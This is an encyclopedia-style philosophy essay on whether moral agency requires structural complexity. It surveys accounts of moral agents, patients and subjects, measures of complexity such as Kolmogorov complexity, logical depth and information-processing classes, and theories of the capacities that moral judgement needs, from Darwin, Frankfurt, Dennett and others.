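# Does moral agency require structural complexity?

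## Moral agents and two questions about complexity

In moral philosophy, a moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard case. Babies, cats and cars are not moral agents, and philosophers disagree about what adults have that these lack. One proposal is structural complexity, meaning how many different parts, states and dependencies a system's internal organisation has. On this proposal, a being whose internal organisation is too simple could not judge anything right or wrong. Opponents reply that quite simple systems might qualify, or that moral agency depends on some particular capacity, however simple or complex the system that has it.

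A moral agent does not have to be good, or to be doing anything at the moment. A murderer is a moral agent, which is why we can blame him for the murder. An adult who is asleep is also a moral agent, because she still has the capacity even when she is not using it.

### Agents, patients and subjects

A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. An infant is a moral patient, so someone who hurts an infant wrongs the infant, regardless of how the parents feel. Yet nobody blames an infant for screaming at night. Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients.

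How far moral agents and moral patients overlap depends on one's moral theory. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, contrasts two views of patients, or "moral recipients." For Kantians, only persons are agents or patients, and cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. For utilitarians, we owe consideration to every being that can feel, so many patients are not agents. Haksar doubts that there could be an agent who is not a patient, except in a weak sense of "agent" that includes robots and corporations. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being with no experiences could meet fairly demanding standards for moral agency. If only beings with experiences are patients, such a being would be an agent but not a patient, which gives a reason to question Haksar's doubt.

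Suppose a dog finds its owner crying, leaves its food and lies down against her legs out of concern for her, not because it hopes for a reward. The dog is a moral patient, but that term doesn't cover its motive, and few people would call the dog responsible for its kindness. Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, introduced a third category for such animals. A moral subject is a being that acts, at least sometimes, from moral motives such as concern for another, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible. His example is Grace, an elephant who tried to lift the dying matriarch of another family back onto her feet and stayed beside her for an hour after failing. Rowlands takes no position on what actually moved Grace and argues only that nothing in logic or in our concepts rules out a moral motive.

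He separates subjects from agents because someone can have a motive without being open to evaluation for it. Suppose, he writes, that his wife has secretly hypnotised him, so that whenever she says "Rosebud" he feels an irresistible desire to mop the floor. The desire is a real motive and, together with his beliefs about mops and floors, explains what he does. But he deserves neither praise nor blame for the mopping, since the desire is outside his control.

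Most philosophers have thought that moral motives are different in this respect. They argue that a good moral motive is one its owner ought to embrace, and a bad one is one she ought to resist. Since "ought" implies "can", it makes no sense to say that she ought to embrace or resist a motive she has no control over, so they conclude that such a motive is not a moral one. Rowlands rejects the demand for control. In a review of his book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, published under the same title, Pierce (2013) explains that Rowlands thinks every moral agent is a moral subject, but a moral subject need not be an agent.

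Rowlands's category of moral subjects has critics. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, points to a prominent theory of responsibility on which we praise and blame people for the quality of will they show. Delon argues that if acting for a moral reason takes as little as Rowlands thinks, then on that theory being responsible may take equally little, and the dog is either less moral or more responsible than Rowlands allows. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, objects that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons without acting for them. The category could turn out to be empty, or no different from a neighbouring one. The term is still useful, because we need it to state the possibility that a being acts from kindness but is not answerable for it.

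### What "moral agent" can mean

Writers use "moral agent" to mean at least four things: a being that has moral obligations, one that is open to praise and blame, one that acts competently in moral matters, and one that acts for moral reasons. An ordinary adult fits all four descriptions, so it seldom matters which one a writer means. Semler shows how easily definitions conflate them. Haksar's definition covers accountability, duties, and praise and blame, but does not make clear whether an agent needs all of these. The philosopher Gary Watson starts from competence in moral matters and then adds autonomy and accountability, without specifying whether these are part of what an agent is or only things that a competent one needs.

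In unusual cases, one sense can apply without another. Haksar observes that we tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may punish it if that does some good, but do not think that it deserves to suffer. The child seems to have an obligation without being open to blame. *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* presents the contrary view that anything subject to moral standards is already accountable under them. Haksar's case shows obligation without blame if a parent who says "ought" is stating a duty that the child already has, but not if she is training the child towards duties it will have later.

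A person might also be open to blame without being morally competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry retells Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, whose father, an evil dictator, raised him to be a sadistic tyrant too. JoJo does what he wants and is happy to be the man he is, but his upbringing has left him unable to appreciate fully that his cruelty is wrong. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think blame can be fair even when the wrongdoer cannot see the wrong. Psychopathy raises the possibility that some real people are open to blame while lacking moral competence.

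Acting competently is also different from acting for moral reasons. A shop assistant may give every customer the right change only because there is a camera over the till. Philosophers disagree about what a moral reason is. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Haksar describes a family rescuing one of its members from a burning house. Critics of Kant think better of the rescuers if they acted from affection rather than duty. Kantians reply that rescuers who act from affection are not exercising moral agency at that moment.

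The sense of "moral agency" one chooses affects how much structure a moral agent could need. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, builds definitions from a schema: moral agents have certain abilities, these enable certain actions, and the actions justify certain responses from others. A condition can be necessary under one way of filling in the schema and unnecessary under another. Nailer distinguishes basic from flexible moral agency. The basic kind needs only the ability to have desires about other beings' mental states, such as wanting someone's pain to stop, and it makes sense of praise and blame as attitudes. The flexible kind needs the ability to guide one's behaviour by moral reasons, and so to justify oneself and to improve. Nailer tentatively dates the basic kind to about 18 months of age and finds it possible in a few other species. He concludes that the flexible kind appears no earlier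 than about three and a half years and only in humans. Semler says that toddlers are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. She and Nailer could reach these different verdicts while agreeing on all the facts about toddlers.

As before, "moral agent" means a being that can both act for moral reasons and be held responsible by others for what it does. This is close to Semler's definition. If the comforting dog acts from concern but is not answerable for what it does, it is a moral subject but not a moral agent. "Responsible" here means morally accountable. A small child who leaves a tap running causes the flood, but that alone does not make the child accountable for it.

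### A question about agents and a question about ethics

Most of the argument over complexity concerns whether a being must have some minimum of internal structure to be a moral agent. It is easy to confuse this with the question of whether anything ethical, such as good and bad, right and wrong, or obligations between beings, could exist in a world without complex beings.

A world inhabited only by very simple creatures that feel pain, and can do nothing about their own or each other's, would contain no moral agents. A utilitarian of the kind Haksar describes would still count the creatures as moral patients, and would presumably add that their pain is bad. A Kantian would not count them as persons, and therefore would not count them as patients. So one can consistently hold that every moral agent must be complex and that a world of simple beings could contain something of ethical importance.

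Showing that a simple moral agent is possible would probably answer the question about ethics too. If such an agent is possible, then presumably so is a world that contains only simple moral agents, and some of what they did there would be right or wrong. But a proof that no simple being could be a moral agent would leave open whether the pain of simple creatures matters.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

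Both questions are about what complexity is necessary for, so the meaning of "necessary" determines which examples count against which claims. In *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, Swartz (1997) defines A as a necessary condition for B if the absence of A guarantees the absence of B, and as a sufficient condition if the presence of A guarantees the presence of B. Having four sides is necessary for being a square, since nothing without four sides is a square, but it is not sufficient, since a trapezoid also has four sides. One condition can also be both necessary and sufficient for another, or neither.

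If complexity is necessary for moral agency, then every moral agent is complex, and only a moral agent that is not complex can refute that claim. If complexity is sufficient, then everything complex is a moral agent, and only something complex that is not a moral agent can refute that claim.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would not refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity is necessary for moral agency | A simple being that is a moral agent | A complex being that is not a moral agent |
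| Complexity is sufficient for moral agency | A complex being that is not a moral agent | A simple being that is a moral agent |
| Complexity is both necessary and sufficient | Either of these beings | A simple being that is not a moral agent |
| Nothing ethical could exist without complex beings | A world without complex beings in which something is good, bad, right or wrong | A complex being that is not a moral agent |

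Structural complexity is not sufficient for moral agency. A newborn baby has an extremely intricate brain and a rainforest has a great many interacting parts, but neither is a moral agent. Complexity of the right kind may be sufficient, but then we need to know what makes it the right kind. If the answer is that it gives a being the ability to understand and act on moral reasons, then that ability, not the complexity itself, explains why the being is a moral agent.

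The necessity claim is harder to refute, because a counterexample has to be both simple and a moral agent. The comforting dog is neither, since it has a complicated brain and, on Rowlands's own account, is not a moral agent. Bacteria are much simpler, and Semler notes that some minimal theories count them as agents because their behaviour is directed at goals. These theories also count simple computer programs that learn from reward. But this sense of agency has nothing to do with morality.

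The fact that every moral agent we know of is complex doesn't prove the necessity claim either. Swartz gives the example of a textbook that listed good batteries among the necessary conditions for hearing music from a Walkman. Batteries are usually needed, but a Walkman can also run from the wall with an adapter, so the necessary condition is a source of power. Someone who had only seen Walkmans with batteries could easily have missed this. We may be in a similar position with complexity and moral agency, since nearly all our examples of moral agents belong to one species.

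The necessity claim also needs some indication of how much complexity moral agency requires. Suppose a single number c could measure a being's complexity. The claim would then be that every moral agent has c of at least k, for some threshold k. A moral agent with c equal to 50 would refute every version that sets k above 50, but not the others. So a surprisingly simple agent might only lower the threshold. Refuting the claim outright would require an agent so simple that no level below it would count as complex.

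### Two ways of being necessary

Having four sides is part of what a square is. Oxygen, by contrast, is necessary for human life because of how our bodies happen to work, and we could learn this only by studying bodies, not by thinking about the word "life." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* makes a similar distinction. If Penelope remembers giving a lecture, the lecture must be in the past, because that is part of what remembering is. The entry calls such conditions constitutive and separates them from conditions in physics and biology, which depend on causes or laws of nature.

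Complexity could be necessary for moral agency in either way. It is constitutively necessary if having a rich internal organisation is part of what it is to be a moral agent. For example, someone might think that a moral agent must be able to step back from its desires and govern them by its values, and that this ability consists in having several layers of states that act on one another. Complexity is only derivatively necessary if moral agency consists in certain capacities that any physical system needs a good deal of structure to have. In that case complexity is like the oxygen, and a disembodied mind without parts, if one could exist, might be a moral agent without being complex.

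An argument for derived necessity has two premises. The first is that a moral agent must have certain capacities, and the second is that no physical system can have those capacities without some minimum amount of structure. A critic can attack either one. Semler argues similarly about consciousness. She takes four capacities that moral agency is supposed to require (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) and asks whether a being could have each one without consciousness. One can ask the same question about complexity, though the answers might well differ.

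The two kinds of necessity also face different counterexamples. If the claim is that complexity is part of what moral agency is, a coherent description of a simple moral agent refutes it, even if nobody could build one. If the necessity is derived, imagining such a being proves very little, just as a story about people who live without oxygen proves nothing about human biology. The critic would have to show that a simple physical system could have the capacities that moral agency requires.

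## What structural complexity could mean

The claim that moral agents must be complex needs a measure of complexity. Using a single number c was a convenient simplification, because there are several candidates for c and they rank even ordinary things in different orders. One can count a system's parts, find the length of its shortest description, measure how much computation it takes to produce that description, or look at how the system processes information.

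### Number of parts

Structural complexity could mean having many parts, but the number depends on what we call a part. A human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, while an old-fashioned thermostat has only a metal strip that bends with heat, a switch and a few screws, so counting these parts makes the brain more complex, as expected. But a thermostat contains vastly more atoms than a bacterium because it is bigger, so counting atoms makes the thermostat the more complex of the two. If we count working components, such as switches in the thermostat and protein molecules in the bacterium, the bacterium is more complex.

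Repetition is also a problem for measuring complexity by counting parts. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett considers a bottle of sterile nutrient solution into which someone drops a single bacterium, which multiplies until its descendants fill the bottle. Bennett judges that one bacterium is much more complex than none, but only slightly less complex than the whole bottleful, although the number of parts has grown enormously. Counting only different parts would make a heap of gravel extremely complex, because no two stones have quite the same shape.

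### Length of the shortest description

Kolmogorov complexity measures how far one can compress a description of a thing. We first describe the thing as a string of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print exactly s and then stop:

K(s) = min{|p| : U(p) = s}

Here U is the universal computer, p is a program and |p| is the program's length in bits. A million zeros have a very low K, because a short instruction to print 0 a million times produces them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, because there is no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain the whole string. Switching to another universal computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, because any universal computer can simulate any other.

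A random string therefore has the highest possible K for its length, but no organisation. Bennett concludes that K measures randomness. A genome must satisfy many constraints for the organism to live, so it contains less information than a random sequence of the same length. Much of the information it does contain records accidents of evolution. According to the lecture slides *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010), a better measure would give low values for both simple order and plain randomness, and high values where many different things interact strongly.

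The random string isn't a moral agent, so it doesn't refute the claim that a moral agent must have high Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett's thought experiment in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) is a stronger objection. He imagines replacing every chance event in the earth's history with the output of a deterministic program that merely looks random. The complex objects in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program would generate the whole history. Bennett does not discuss moral agency, but if people evolved there, they would presumably deliberate, apologise and blame one another much as we do. It is hard to believe that they would fail to be moral agents because their accidents were pseudorandom.

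Bennett also considers mutual information, which measures the dependence between parts. It is the number of bits saved by describing two parts together instead of separately. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal have a lot of it because they share a genome. But so do fragments of smashed glass, whose broken surfaces match down to the atoms. Bennett rejects mutual information as a measure of complexity because smashing something can produce so much of it in an instant.

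### Logical depth

Bennett proposes logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing. A million zeros are shallow, because their program is short and fast. A random string is also shallow, because its program, though long, only prints a string it already contains. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the obvious short program has to calculate the first million digits and throw them away, though nobody has proved there is no shortcut. Bennett counts a fossil as deep, because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution.

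The exact definition also accounts for programs that are nearly the shortest. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. In other words, any hypothesis on which the object arose more quickly contains at least s bits of unexplained coincidence. Bennett used this definition to prove that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He called this the "slow growth law".

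Depth deals well with random strings, but it is a poor measure of what a moral agent has. It measures evidence of a long history, which can survive after the thing has stopped working. This suited Bennett, who wanted a measure that counts dead bodies and books as complex even though they do nothing. But a person's brain is about as deep a minute after death as a minute before, though the person is no longer a moral agent. Depth also depends surprisingly little on size. Bennett notes that a small fragment of a system can contain evidence of the whole system's depth, and gives a single DNA molecule as an example of something that carries evidence of a nontrivial history.

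A deep object also does not have to be organised for any purpose. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, points out that Bitcoin mining, in which computers perform long calculations with no known shortcut, increases the logical depth of the world without any evident benefit. Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, studies "sophistication", a measure of the planning in an object rather than its history, and proves that for infinite strings it is equivalent to depth up to a constant. The proof does not apply directly to descriptions of brains, which are finite, but the two ideas are more closely related than they seem.

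There is no general method for calculating either K or depth. We can prove that a string has a low K by finding a short program for it, but we can't prove that a particular string is random. With exponential effort, we can in principle prove that an object is deep, but not that it is shallow. So if moral agency required a high K, we could never prove that a being met the requirement, and if it required great depth, we could never prove that a being fell short. In either case, we would have to rely on estimates.

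### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems by what they do with incoming information. They discuss agency in general and do not commit to one definition. They look inside the system because behaviour can mislead. The best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, and a thermostat counts as an agent under some definitions based only on what a system can do.

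In a Class I system, the output at each moment depends only on the input at that moment:

R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t)

I(t) is the input at time t, R(t) is the output, and ε(t) is random noise that averages zero. The gain α(t) is the factor by which the system scales the input. It may drift over time, but the input never affects it. Anyone who knew the gain could therefore work out the input from the output, apart from the noise. Kagan and colleagues give ordinary resistors, decision trees, on/off thermostats and Rube Goldberg machines as examples. A Rube Goldberg machine is a long chain of levers, marbles and candles that performs a trivial task. It stays in Class I however many parts it has, because each part only passes on what it received from the one before.

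A Class II system puts its input through a fixed transformation T:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

T can filter, reshape or threshold the input so that nobody could recover it from the output. The system may also have internal states that carry traces of earlier inputs, but T stays the same. Bang-bang thermostats are one example, and Kagan and colleagues suggest that type I blindsight may be another. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex. They respond to things they are not aware of seeing, and they report no sense of agency when they do.

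In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes with the system's own activity:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

The subscripts count steps in time. The first line is the Class II equation, except that T can now change from one step to the next. The second line gives the adaptation rule G, which uses the current transformation and the output the system has just produced to determine the transformation that will apply to the next input. Examples include biological neural networks and Hebbian learning, in which connections between cells that are active together grow stronger. A system belongs to the highest class that any of its processes reaches. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that all Class III systems are agents.

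The paper illustrates each class with a simulated system. The Class I model is a thermostatic switch that alternates between two gains. The Class II model is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. Voltage changes its internal state, η, which fades when the voltage stops. Its resistance is R_off(1 − η) + R_on η. The Class III model adds two variables to the memristor, A and b, so that an outside signal u reaches it as the voltage Au + b. A and b shift slowly in response to running averages of the memristor's activity, much as a sense receptor becomes more or less sensitive with use.

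Kagan and colleagues feed each model a smooth wave and plot output against input. The switch gives two fixed lines, one for each gain. The plain memristor traces a loop, because the current at a given voltage depends on what came before, and the loop is the same each time. The adaptive memristor's loop drifts and changes shape. In a second test, the input speeds up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The adaptive memristor's gain rises clearly, while the plain one's settles at a constant value. A third test measures the delay between input and output, which grows steadily only in the adaptive model.

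These tests can distinguish the three models. But the models behave as they do because of the equations Kagan and colleagues wrote for them, so the results are not evidence that agency requires Class III. A changing gain would also not be enough to place an unfamiliar system in Class III, since the gain of a Class I system may drift too. One would have to show that the system's own activity caused the change.

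### Where the classes run together

Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II. But IEEE's *Bang-bang Control* gives "on-off control" as another name for bang-bang control, and the thermostat as its most common everyday example. Perhaps the intended difference is memory. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last. The thermostat has to store that one fact, so it would belong in Class II. A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 degrees stores nothing, so it would belong in Class I.

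But the cruder thermostat does not fit Class I either. Its heating is on at both 12 and 18 degrees, so nobody could work out the temperature from the output. It has no memory, like a Class I system, but it discards information, like a Class II system. Decision trees have the same problem, since they often give the same answer to different inputs. The simulated thermostat avoids this problem only because it lacks the feature that makes something a thermostat, which is switching in response to the input. Instead, a signal of fixed frequency switches it between its two gains.

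The line between Class II and Class III matters more, because agency is supposed to lie beyond it. The plain memristor's resistance changes with its history, so its effect on the input changes too. Kagan and colleagues still call its transformation fixed, because the law behind these changes stays the same. But the laws behind A and b in the adaptive memristor also stay the same. If we count A and b as internal states alongside η, the adaptive memristor becomes a Class II system with more memory. We can do this with any Class III system whose adaptation rule G is fixed, by treating T_t as the system's state and the two equations as a single unchanging rule. Even a brain would be in Class II if we described it by the laws of physics, which do not change when it learns.

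Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. Kagan and colleagues reject this because it would make agency a matter of perspective and not an objective feature of the system. Their objection gives us a reason to hope that Abel and colleagues are wrong, but it doesn't tell us which variables are states and which belong to the transformation. Kagan and colleagues could use speed to distinguish the two. A and b change much more slowly than η, so it is natural to think of them as settings and of η as memory. This test would often work, but speed is a matter of degree, so membership of Class III would also be a matter of degree.

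The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a real case of the same ambiguity. It swims straight for about a second at a time, then tumbles briefly and changes direction. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains that it compares the present concentration of a chemical with that of a few seconds ago, and tumbles less when conditions are improving. To do this, it uses enzymes that add small chemical groups called methyl groups to its receptors or remove them. In the model in *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the rates of addition and removal depend on how active the receptors are and not directly on the concentration outside. The bacterium thus adjusts its receptors in response to their own output, as the second Class III equation describes. But *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* describes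 the delayed change in methylation as a short-term memory, and a memory under a fixed law is characteristic of Class II.

If we put the bacterium in Class III, the class contains some very simple things. The adaptive memristor has only a few variables, and MENACE, a set of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses, would qualify too.

### Comparing the measures

The definitions are enough for a rough comparison of a thermostat, a random string, a bacterium and a human brain, though nobody can calculate exact values. In this comparison, the description of each physical system lists its working components and their connections, and the random string is as long as the description of the brain.

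| Measure | Thermostat | Random string | Bacterium | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of atoms | Second | Depends on what carries it | Third | First |
| Number of working components | Fourth | First, counting each bit | Third | Second |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Fourth | First | Third | Second |
| Logical depth | Shallow as a bare design, probably deep as a manufactured object | Shallow | Deep | Deep |
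| Class of information processing | I or II | None, since it processes nothing | III, or II if methylation counts as memory | III |

The random string ranks first in Kolmogorov complexity and last in logical depth. The thermostat has more atoms than the bacterium but fewer working components. Its logical depth depends on how much we include. A bare design is too short to contain much evidence of a history, but a real thermostat, with its standard screws and printed dial, is plausible only in a world that has already produced engineers. The bacterium has far fewer components than the brain, but it may be in the same class of information processing.

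### The measure that a complexity requirement needs

The measures based on parts, description length and history don't capture what a system can do now, which matters for moral agency. A living brain and a dead one could have the same number of cells and equally long descriptions. A defender of the complexity requirement therefore needs a measure of functional organisation, meaning how a system's internal states affect one another and its behaviour. The hierarchy of Kagan and colleagues is such a measure, but it is coarse if it puts bacteria and people in the same class.

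In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require more of an agent. It must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. They describe someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She values the exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, and thinks there is a 0.8 chance of rain. Walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and she should take the bus if that is worth more than −3. To compare the options, she has to copy her model of the world and try out a different action in each copy, which a thermostat does not do.

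Adlam and colleagues set learning aside and assume that the agent's values are fixed. A system could then meet their three conditions by following one unchanging procedure. That would seem to put it in Class II, which Kagan and colleagues say contains no agents. So the two accounts disagree about the kind of organisation agency requires, as well as the amount. Neither gives a sufficient condition for moral agency, since someone who cares only about exercise and dry clothes could satisfy both.

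Complexity is better defined relative to a capacity, as the smallest number of internal states and dependencies that a physical system needs for that capacity. The thermostat with two thresholds, for example, must sometimes heat the room at 20 degrees and sometimes not. A device that senses only the present temperature and has only one internal state would always do the same thing at 20 degrees, so the task requires at least two states. Adding idle parts would not change this minimum.

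On this definition, the capacity determines the threshold k, so k is no longer arbitrary. A defender of derived necessity would have to show that this minimum is large for some capacity that moral agency involves. A defender of constitutive necessity could use the same measure, but would still have to explain why the organisation is itself part of being a moral agent.

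## The capacities that moral judgement is said to need

If capacities determine the threshold, the case for a complexity requirement depends on which capacities moral agents must have and how much structure each of them takes. Written out for a single capacity, the two-premise argument runs as follows:

1. A moral agent must have capacity C.
2. No system can have C without internal structure S.
3. Therefore, no system without S is a moral agent.

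If moral agency requires several capacities, it requires at least as much structure as the capacity that needs the most. The argument that moral agency requires structural complexity therefore succeeds if even one of these capacities requires it. The total may be less than the sum of what each capacity needs separately, since one memory can serve several capacities, or more, since connecting them also takes structure.

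C also has to mean the same thing in both premises. "Reflection", for example, could mean something as weak as a device checking its own reading or as strong as a person reconsidering how she has lived. If moral agents need reflection in the weak sense, and reflection in the strong sense requires a complex mind, it doesn't follow that moral agents need complex minds.

### Social instincts and memory

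Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as ours. He explained this in four steps. First, social instincts lead an animal to enjoy company, feel some sympathy for its fellows and help them. Second, as its intellect grows, it often recalls its past actions and motives. Hunger is brief and hard to recall vividly after a meal, whereas the social instincts are always present, so an animal that remembers snatching food from a companion feels dissatisfied because it went against those instincts. Third, language lets the community express how each member ought to act, and sympathy makes the members care about that opinion. Fourth, habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the community's wishes.

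The second step requires motives that last for different lengths of time, a record of which motive won, and some way to compare that record with what the animal feels now, so a creature without memory could not have a conscience of this kind. This structure is more complex than a thermostat's, but it isn't obviously vast, and Darwin does not say how much of a human-sized intellect the process uses. He also claims only that social instincts and intellect are sufficient for a conscience. Deriving premise 1 from his account requires the further claim that there is no other way to acquire one.

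Darwin thought that consciences could differ in what they approved of. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution. Darwin doubted this, and thought the bees would have a feeling of right and wrong either way.

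But a lasting motive is not necessarily a moral one. Suppose a man has hated his neighbour for thirty years. One night, in a moment of pity, he pulls the neighbour out of a frozen pond. By morning the pity has gone, the hatred is back, and he wishes he had walked on. He acted on a brief impulse against an enduring one and regrets it, but he does not judge that he did wrong. Darwin could answer that hatred is not a social instinct. In that case, regret is moral because of the kind of instinct involved rather than the structure of memory and comparison.

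### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1971 essay, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

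Frankfurt distinguishes second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats addicts. The doctor wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but he doesn't want to take the drug. He therefore has a second-order desire for the craving without wanting the craving to become his will. Frankfurt holds that being a person requires second-order volitions, not just second-order desires like the doctor's.

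Frankfurt then compares two addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him, but it never is. The other addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He too may want both to take the drug and to abstain, but he has no preference about which desire moves him. A wanton may be intelligent and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the will he has. Frankfurt counts very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons.

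Frankfurt holds that a person needs mental states on at least two levels, with the higher ones directed at the lower ones. A person must also be rational, because in his view only a rational being can become critically aware of its own will.

Frankfurt was writing about persons and free will, so applying his account to moral agency takes another step. He points out that second-order volitions need not express a moral view, and that people can form them capriciously. He also denies that responsibility requires free will. A third addict is delighted with his addiction and would renew the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to, but he may still be responsible for taking the drug, since he wants the craving to move him. A defender of premise 1 would have to argue that a wanton cannot be responsible because it takes no side among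 its desires.

Christine Korsgaard asks for more than a preference among desires. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it really gives them a reason to act. Suppose a colleague has insulted me and I want to send him a cruel letter. If I were a wanton, I would send it if that desire was strongest. Frankfurt's person might want the anger not to win. Korsgaard's agent asks whether the insult justifies the letter. To do that, I have to represent the insult as my ground for wanting to write, and I need some standard for judging whether it is a good ground. Korsgaard calls this power to govern oneself by such judgements normative self-government. (She also argues that being an agent at all commits one to morality, which is a further claim.)

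### Attitudes about attitudes

Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood*, published five years after Frankfurt's essay, sets out six necessary conditions for being a person. We must be able to treat the being as rational, to explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires, and to take a certain attitude, or "stance", towards it. It must be able to reciprocate that stance, to communicate in language, and to be conscious in a special way that amounts to self-consciousness. The first three conditions depend on one another, and each of the others depends on those before it.

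To reciprocate, a being must have attitudes about attitudes, such as a belief about what someone else wants. Language requires a third level, as in "I intend you to recognise that I want you to leave", where the three attitudes are intending, recognising and wanting. Dennett takes this requirement from Paul Grice's theory of meaning. Suppose a man's daughter breaks a dish, and he leaves the pieces where his wife will see them. He intends her to form a belief, which makes two levels. But he hasn't told her anything, because his plan works even if she never realises that he had one.

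Dennett holds that self-consciousness matters for responsibility because when we hold people responsible, we ask them why they acted and try to argue them out of acting that way again. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, he argues that someone can take part in this exchange only if she was aware of what she was doing. If nobody could ever reason with her about a matter, we could not hold her responsible for it.

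All this supports premise 1, but Dennett's account casts doubt on premise 2. He denies that a system must contain a separate representation for each attitude we attribute to it. A bird that feigns a broken wing to lure a predator from its nest is exploiting the predator's false belief, so an explanation of the trick mentions attitudes about attitudes. But neither the bird nor evolution needs to have thought about the predator's beliefs. Similarly, people don't usually think through Grice's three levels when they say they won't be home for supper. We therefore can't work out how many levels there are inside a system by counting the levels in a description of it.

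Dennett makes an exception for Frankfurt's second-order volitions, where he thinks the structure must be present in conscious thought, as a dialogue with oneself. He argues that to change one of your own desires, you have to treat yourself much as you would another person, with arguments, threats or bribes. Wilson points out that in Dennett's account, reciprocity involves second-order attitudes, communication third-order ones, and self-consciousness second-order ones. Self-consciousness, the most advanced condition, has fewer levels than communication, the one before it. So even for Dennett, the number of levels is a poor guide to how much structure a capacity takes.

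### Rules and concepts

Other philosophers begin with competence in moral matters. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) quotes the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who defines a moral agent as one that can make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases. Himma thinks a choice is free only if the agent is the direct cause of its own behaviour. If someone injects you with a drug that makes you uncontrollably angry, for example, you have not freely chosen what you do next.

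Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong into several abilities. An agent needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and it must grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also notice the facts that make a rule relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head. Finally, it must apply the rule correctly in clear cases, such as recognising that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

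How much structure these abilities need depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. In a world with one rule and two kinds of situation, a device with a couple of states could apply the rule. In ours, people can kill one another with guns, fire, poison or a loosened bolt, and an agent that recognised only guns would miss many murders. Much of the complexity would therefore come from noticing what is relevant, even if the rule itself were short.

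Semler gives a similar but more detailed list of four capacities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Her sense of action is demanding, since it requires that beliefs, desires and intentions cause what the agent does in the right way.

Semler suggests that having concepts requires meeting the generality constraint, which comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and that dogs are scary. Someone who can think that stealing is wrong and that singing is harmless should be able to consider the thought that singing is wrong, even if she would never believe it. If a child could use "wrong" only for hitting her brother, we would suspect that the word was just part of her name for hitting him. Semler adds that an agent with moral concepts can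 plausibly tell moral norms from conventional ones.

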